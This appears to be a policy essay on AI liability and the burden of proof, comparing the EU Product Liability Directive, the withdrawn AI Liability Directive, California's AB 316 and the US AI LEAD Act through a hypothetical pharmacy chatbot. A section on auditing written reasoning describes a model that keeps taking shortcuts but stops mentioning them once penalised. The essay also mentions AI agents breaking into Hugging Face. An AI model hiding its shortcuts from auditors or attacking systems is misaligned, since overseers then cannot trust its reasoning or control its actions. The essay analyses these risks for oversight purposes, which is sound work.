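The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against.

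| Arrangement | What the developer does before release | Can officials block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishes its framework and a summary of its risk assessment | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishes similar documents | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | There is no approval step, but the Commission can intervene later |
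| White House accord | Sets up controls and hires an auditor | No |
| UK offshore safety case | Persuades the regulator | Yes, the platform stays shut until the regulator accepts the case |

### Proposals to require proof before release

California is considering stronger rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing, annual audits and the ability to shut models down. Moses says a newer law, SB 813, creates a system of government-approved auditors but doesn't require any developer to use one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. The state released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting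 even stronger* (2026). Moses found no existing law that sets a safety standard a frontier model must meet before release.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators and a government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to find problems while the model had limited influence. As with the Senate's draft bill, much would depend on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Wasil and colleagues would have the developer lose, and so would Buhl and colleagues if regulators had to accept a safety case before granting a licence.

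Safety work can be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its new security measures for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. The company's description doesn't make clear how much of this cost a legal duty would add. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case mainly adds paperwork for a developer that already manages risk well. A developer that doesn't would also have to pay for the missing safety work, which the requirement is meant to make it do.

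Delay is a more serious objection when the new model is safer than the one people already use. If a new version of the pharmacy's assistant would prevent ten dangerous answers a day, a 90-day review would let 900 more reach customers. A regulator could allow urgent fixes immediately and review them afterwards, as long as the developer didn't add new abilities at the same time.

Strict rules may also benefit large companies. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Fortune that competitors might not be able to absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable because much of the cost is fixed. A $20 million safety case would cost 4 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, but only 0.04 percent for one with $50 billion.

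A revenue threshold protects small companies, but it also exempts those with dangerous models. A better rule would base the duty on what the system can do and how many people use it, and would let small developers reuse templates and shared tests. The pharmacy's start-up supplier would then need a short safety case about doses, while a company whose model can break into computers would need a much longer one, whatever its revenue.

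### When written reasoning stops being good evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this text for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning something its developer has forbidden. Clymer and colleagues ranked arguments based on such reasoning among the best available in 2024. These arguments work only if the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions, and training can weaken that connection.

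Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. An auditor who counted only the mentions could not tell which had happened.

Even without such a penalty, a model that could solve hard problems without writing out the steps would leave an auditor less to read. A developer could test whether its model can hide its reasoning when told to, but the test would not measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

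A safety case that relies on a model's written reasoning should state how often that reasoning reveals the behaviour in question. A developer can measure this in tests where it knows what the model did. If a model takes 200 shortcuts and only 150 appear in its reasoning, an auditor who reads the reasoning will miss at least a quarter of them. The developer would need to repeat the measurement after every significant round of training and record any rewards or penalties that affected the reasoning. Without that history, an auditor who sees fewer shortcuts in the reasoning could conclude that the model has become safer when its reasoning only reveals less.

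The burden of proof affects whether a developer pays to keep its model's reasoning readable and informative. A developer that must persuade a regulator before release has a reason to do so, because it can use the reasoning as evidence in its safety case. If an injured person must instead prove what went wrong afterwards, less informative reasoning makes the developer's defence easier.

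## Laws and proposals on proving harm by AI

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should need less evidence to win compensation when software injures them. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and causation, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the new directive, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect or causation in several situations.

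### Who answers for the software

The directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, so cloud services count as well as phone apps. A free chatbot also counts if a company offers it in the course of business. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Suppose an online pharmacy in Germany offers an AI assistant under its own name, using a model from an American developer. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because its name is on the product, and the developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. If the model is defective, a customer it harms can claim full compensation from either company. She doesn't have to work out which of them was careless, whereas under negligence law her claim could fail if she couldn't. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

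A court may still have to decide whether bad advice is a product defect. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from its AI assistant is also only information. That argument seems weak because the assistant writes the answer itself, while a newspaper only prints what a columnist wrote, but the courts have yet to rule on it.

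### What the developer must hand over

Under Article 9, the customer must first sue and present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present technical material in an easily understandable form. The defendant can also ask for the customer's evidence.

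This weakens the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues described, because the customer needs only a plausible claim to get access to the records. This is a large change in countries where courts seldom order companies to produce documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the new rules, reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged the duty goes further than its existing law. The firm also warns that in many EU countries a company cannot keep messages with its in-house lawyers out of a lawsuit. A developer may therefore be reluctant to write down its doubts, even to its lawyers.

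In the pharmacy customer's case, a proportionate order would probably cover her conversation log, the model version, the pharmacy's instructions to the model, test results on doses, and reports of similar mistakes. A judge is unlikely to order the developer to hand over all its training data.

Countries are applying Article 9 differently. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a guide since updated to August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft lets a court decide only how the defendant presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing. A Danish claimant might therefore obtain a count of similar failures that a Finnish claimant would have to extract from raw logs.

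The duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that routinely deletes conversations may have no log to disclose.

### When full access is not enough

Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined how far disclosure can help a claimant in three cases, involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed that each defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs, then considered the technical difficulties an expert would face in proving fault or a defect. They concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof on victims.

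Proving why an AI caused an accident is hard partly because machine learning finds correlations, which may have nothing to do with causes. If most people in a delivery drone's training images are standing on pavements, the drone may learn to use pavement as a clue that a person is there, and then fail to notice someone lying on a lawn. An expert with the images could see that lawns are rare in them, but would need further experiments to show that this was why the drone hit someone. This is even harder to show if the drone has kept learning since the accident.

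The three cases show how a claim can fail despite full disclosure, but not how often this would happen, because Fernández Llorca and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem. The researchers also concentrated on systems that cause physical damage and left out pure software such as chatbots. A chatbot may be easier to investigate in one respect, since an expert can replay a conversation thousands of times but can't easily restage a street accident.

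### When a judge must presume a defect

Article 10 deals with cases in which the evidence remains incomplete.

| What the claimant establishes | What the judge must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect |
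| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causation is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption, but the directive doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. In German courts, a party rebutting a legal presumption normally has to prove the opposite, so the burden of persuasion shifts to the defendant.

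The last row matters most for opaque systems, and its effect depends on what "likely" means. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true, which is a much higher standard than "more likely than not", so a claimant who only has to show that a defect is likely gains a great deal. In Ireland, the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption would help a claimant only if "likely" means something less than probable.

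"Excessively difficult" is also open to interpretation. Under the preamble, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have used less demanding wording in their draft laws, which might make the presumption easier to obtain there. The directive doesn't clearly allow countries to do this, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

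The German industry federation BDI thinks the new rules go too far. In a statement in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), a public record of lobbying, it says they tilt a balanced system against companies and invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly. Some protection is reasonable, but if judges demanded strong evidence before calling a claim plausible, claimants would again need evidence they could not get.

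### A lethal dose and a plausible mistake

Suppose the pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer to take a lethal dose of a common medicine, and she survives with liver damage. She saved the conversation, and a blood test shows how much she took. She would argue that recommending a lethal dose is an obvious malfunction. If the judge agrees, she doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the model. The judge can also presume causation, because poisoning is a typical result of a dangerous dose.

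A less obvious mistake is harder to prove. Suppose instead that the assistant tells her that two medicines are safe together, and the combination slowly damages her kidneys. A human pharmacist might make the same mistake, so the malfunction is not obvious. She would have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, and would need some evidence that a defect was likely. The developer's logs might show that the assistant gave 40 other customers the same wrong answer. Her expert might also replay the conversation 1,000 times and get the wrong answer 120 times.

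In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that every pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had found a fault in the particular patient's device. A customer could similarly argue that an AI model's overall failure rate makes every copy defective.

### How the developer can answer

The developer's simplest defense is to dispute the facts. Its log may show that the customer spent an hour persuading the assistant to ignore its safeguards, or that she took 20 tablets when the assistant had recommended two. Her own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation, but the developer still owes her the full amount if a third party was partly to blame.

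A harder question is whether a very low failure rate can rebut the presumption of a defect. Suppose pharmacists recommend a dangerous dose once in 100,000 conversations, and the developer's logs show that its assistant does so once in 10 million. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The developer would argue that this standard doesn't require perfection from an assistant a hundred times safer than a pharmacist. The customer would reply that people are entitled to expect not to receive a lethal dose. If courts accept the developer's argument, developers will have a strong reason to count their failures. If courts treat every lethal answer as proof of a defect, a low failure rate won't help the developer in court, and the law will come close to strict liability for each failure.

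Article 11 also provides a "development risk defence", which lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whatever the industry's usual practice. The court's adviser thought, for example, that a European manufacturer could not be expected to know about work that a researcher in Manchuria published only in Chinese.

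The defence gives developers little help when a rare failure is of a known kind. Developers know that language models sometimes invent doses, and 30 million test sessions would probably have revealed a failure that happens once in 10 million. The defect was therefore discoverable, even though the testing would have been expensive. The defence is more likely to succeed when the failure was unpredictable and no existing test could have revealed it. The outcome then depends largely on how specifically the court describes the defect, as it does with foreseeability in negligence.

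The defence also weakens after release, because the directive considers what people could have discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the product, for example by updating its software. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the flaw after the product went on sale. It is also liable if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so developers have less reason to delay improvements than the medical device companies that Galasso and Luo studied. However, a court may take a recall into account.

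Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept the development risk defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. Finland will continue to exclude it. Other countries could remove it for particular kinds of product, such as medical AI, if they can justify this as proportionate and in the public interest.

### Losses and countries that the directive misses

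The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on businesses that sell AI agents, notes that a seller will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear losses from an AI agent. A customer whose agent wastes €5,000 would have to rely on her contract or another area of law to recover the money.

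Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and damage to property used solely for business doesn't count. So Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system couldn't use it either.

The old rules continue to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. The new law's original text covered only products marketed after that date, so a product launched on the day itself would have fallen under neither law. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The date may be harder to apply to AI, because a court may have to decide when a model released in November 2026 and updated every month became a new product.

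A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A customer generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline she may have to use the old law, though judges must interpret it in line with the new rules as far as possible.

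Even where the new law is in force, its meaning will take time to become clear. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that German courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. Countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. Publication should help later claimants, but it also gives a developer with damaging records a reason to settle early.

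### The liability directive that Europe dropped

In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these gaps. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, so companies could have used it. People with financial losses could also have used it where national law allowed claims for those losses.

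Its main presumption covered only one step in the argument. The rejected job applicant would have had to prove that the developer or employer broke a duty meant to protect her, such as a duty to check the training data for bias. She would also have had to show that the system's output caused her loss, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced that output. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, so she would not have needed to trace the bias through the model. For systems that the EU's AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult for her to prove.

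The proposal also let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, in some cases before the claimant had sued. The court would presume that a defendant who refused had broken its duty of care.

Some critics thought this did too little for victims. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, argue that it was a mistake to rely on fault when language models behave unpredictably, and that AI's inherent risks could justify strict liability. Their criticism, like Weil's similar argument, is sound for unpredictable failures, because the presumption never applies if the claimant can't prove a breach.

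Opponents saw the proposal as more regulation on top of the AI Act and the new product liability rules. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The incidents of 2026 revived the argument, and in a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, where the manufacturer has to pay, and wanted the law to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, however, the policy researcher Risto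 Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

If an AI product physically injures someone, the Product Liability Directive already treats its maker much like the maker of any other product. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company but doesn't compensate the people it harmed, so it can't replace a liability law. The remaining gap is narrower than the debate suggested, and consists mainly of financial loss, discrimination, harm to businesses, and accidents during tests of systems that aren't on the European market.

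### What California's AB 316 changes

American lawmakers have done less to change the burden of proof. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The claimant still has to prove her whole case. The law doesn't create a presumption or require the developer to keep or disclose records. It also lets the defendant present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of other people.

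Under AB 316, the pharmacy's developer therefore couldn't deny responsibility by arguing that the model produced the answer by itself. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the answer. For an unpredictable failure, the two arguments are similar, and a competent lawyer would use the second. AB 316 is more useful when several companies are involved, because none of them can blame the software. They can still blame one another, and a company with good records is better able to do that.

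### What the AI LEAD Act would change

In 2025 the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last is strict liability, so a developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". Claimants would have to prove any of these claims to the ordinary "more likely than not" standard.

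To prove careless design, she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, a requirement that Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider unfeasible for some victims. The bill eases it in two ways. She would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, under a malfunction doctrine nearly copied from the Third Restatement. The jury *may* draw that inference, whereas under the European directive the judge *must* presume a defect after an obvious malfunction.

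The bill defines "design" to include training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer therefore could not argue that a behaviour was outside the design because nobody had intended it. But the developer could still argue that the risk was unforeseeable, and foreseeability matters more for unpredictable failures.

The bill has inconsistencies that courts would have to resolve if Congress passed it as written. The alternative-design requirement and the inference both apply to claims of careless design, and the bill doesn't extend either one to strict liability. A customer who chose strict liability might avoid proposing a better design, but she might also be unable to use the inference. The definition of a claimant includes companies, yet the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals and government lawyers.

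In some respects the bill is more favorable to claimants than European law. It covers financial and reputational harm. If a product breaks a safety law, it counts as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce, and the bill mentions no right to rebut this. But a claimant who alleges a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. In Europe, the developer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the claimant would lose under the bill but win in Europe.

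The bill contains no special rules on disclosure. Discovery in American lawsuits is already broad, so claimants could obtain many of the same documents if the developer had kept them.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

Strict liability for a defective product still requires a defect. The proposals that Kahn reported were gaining support in autumn 2026 include a stricter kind that applies even without one. American courts have long held that a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it was careful and the dynamite worked perfectly. They call such activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, and Weil and others want to treat advanced AI the same way.

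Courts ask whether an activity remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care, and whether it is in common use. The pharmacy's assistant would probably not qualify, since its failures are rare and ordinary people use such assistants every day. An experiment in which hundreds of agents practise hacking is much closer to blasting, because few companies run such experiments and a mistake can harm people who have no part in them. The doctrine suits the break-in at Hugging Face better than most of the rare failures that individuals suffer.

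After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. If stricter liability began only when a developer knew that its model could carry out attacks, the developer would have a reason not to test for that ability. The rule should therefore apply to any model that has the ability, whether or not its developer tested for it.

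A developer that publishes an open-source model's weights can't monitor how people use the model, withdraw it or charge them for the risk. Critics fear that strict liability would end such releases and leave AI to a few large companies. The European directive protects volunteers by exempting non-commercial open-source software, but Januschewsky, who builds software himself, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product becomes liable for the model's defects, so an injured customer can still sue that business.

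The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. A developer would avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" only if it could not reasonably have anticipated the change. People routinely remove safeguards from published models, so a developer could hardly call that unexpected. The bill would therefore put a heavy burden on anyone who publishes weights, including people with no money to pay a judgment. The European exemption is fairer to volunteers, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a large company that gives away a dangerous model to attract customers.

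### What good records are worth

The four laws and proposals give developers very different reasons to keep records.

| Law or proposal | If the developer keeps and discloses good records | If it withholds records it has | If it never kept them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | It can rebut a presumed defect or presumed causation | The judge presumes a defect | There is no automatic presumption, but the judge may find proof excessively difficult, and the developer has little to rebut with |
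| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | It could show that it met its duties, or that a breach did not affect the output | For high-risk systems, the court would have presumed a breach | The claimant might have been unable to prove a breach |
| California's AB 316 | It can show that someone else was at fault | Ordinary court penalties apply | The claimant may be unable to prove her case |
| AI LEAD Act | It could show that it took care, which is no defence to strict liability | Ordinary court penalties would apply | The jury could infer a defect but would not have to |

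Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer faces 100 claims a year of €200,000 each. The assistant caused the harm in 60 cases, and the other 40 claims are mistaken or false. Under the European presumptions, a developer without records might lose 50 of the valid claims and 32 of the unfounded ones, and pay €16.4 million. With good records, it might lose all 60 valid claims but only four unfounded ones, and pay €12.8 million, saving €3.6 million a year.

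If claimants had to prove everything without presumptions, the developer would instead have an incentive not to keep records, as in the earlier economic example. It might pay €2.4 million without records and €12 million with them.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the European incentive to keep records depends on how many claims are unfounded. With the same success rates, keeping records saves the developer money if more than about one in five claims is unfounded. A developer whose system caused nearly all the harm would still pay less if it deleted its logs before anyone sued.

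A duty to keep records would remove that option. Under the European directive, people can generally sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Keeping every conversation for that long would conflict with data-protection law, which limits how long companies may hold personal data. A developer could instead keep test results, model versions and failure counts for the full period, and conversations for a shorter time, but none of the four laws and proposals requires this.
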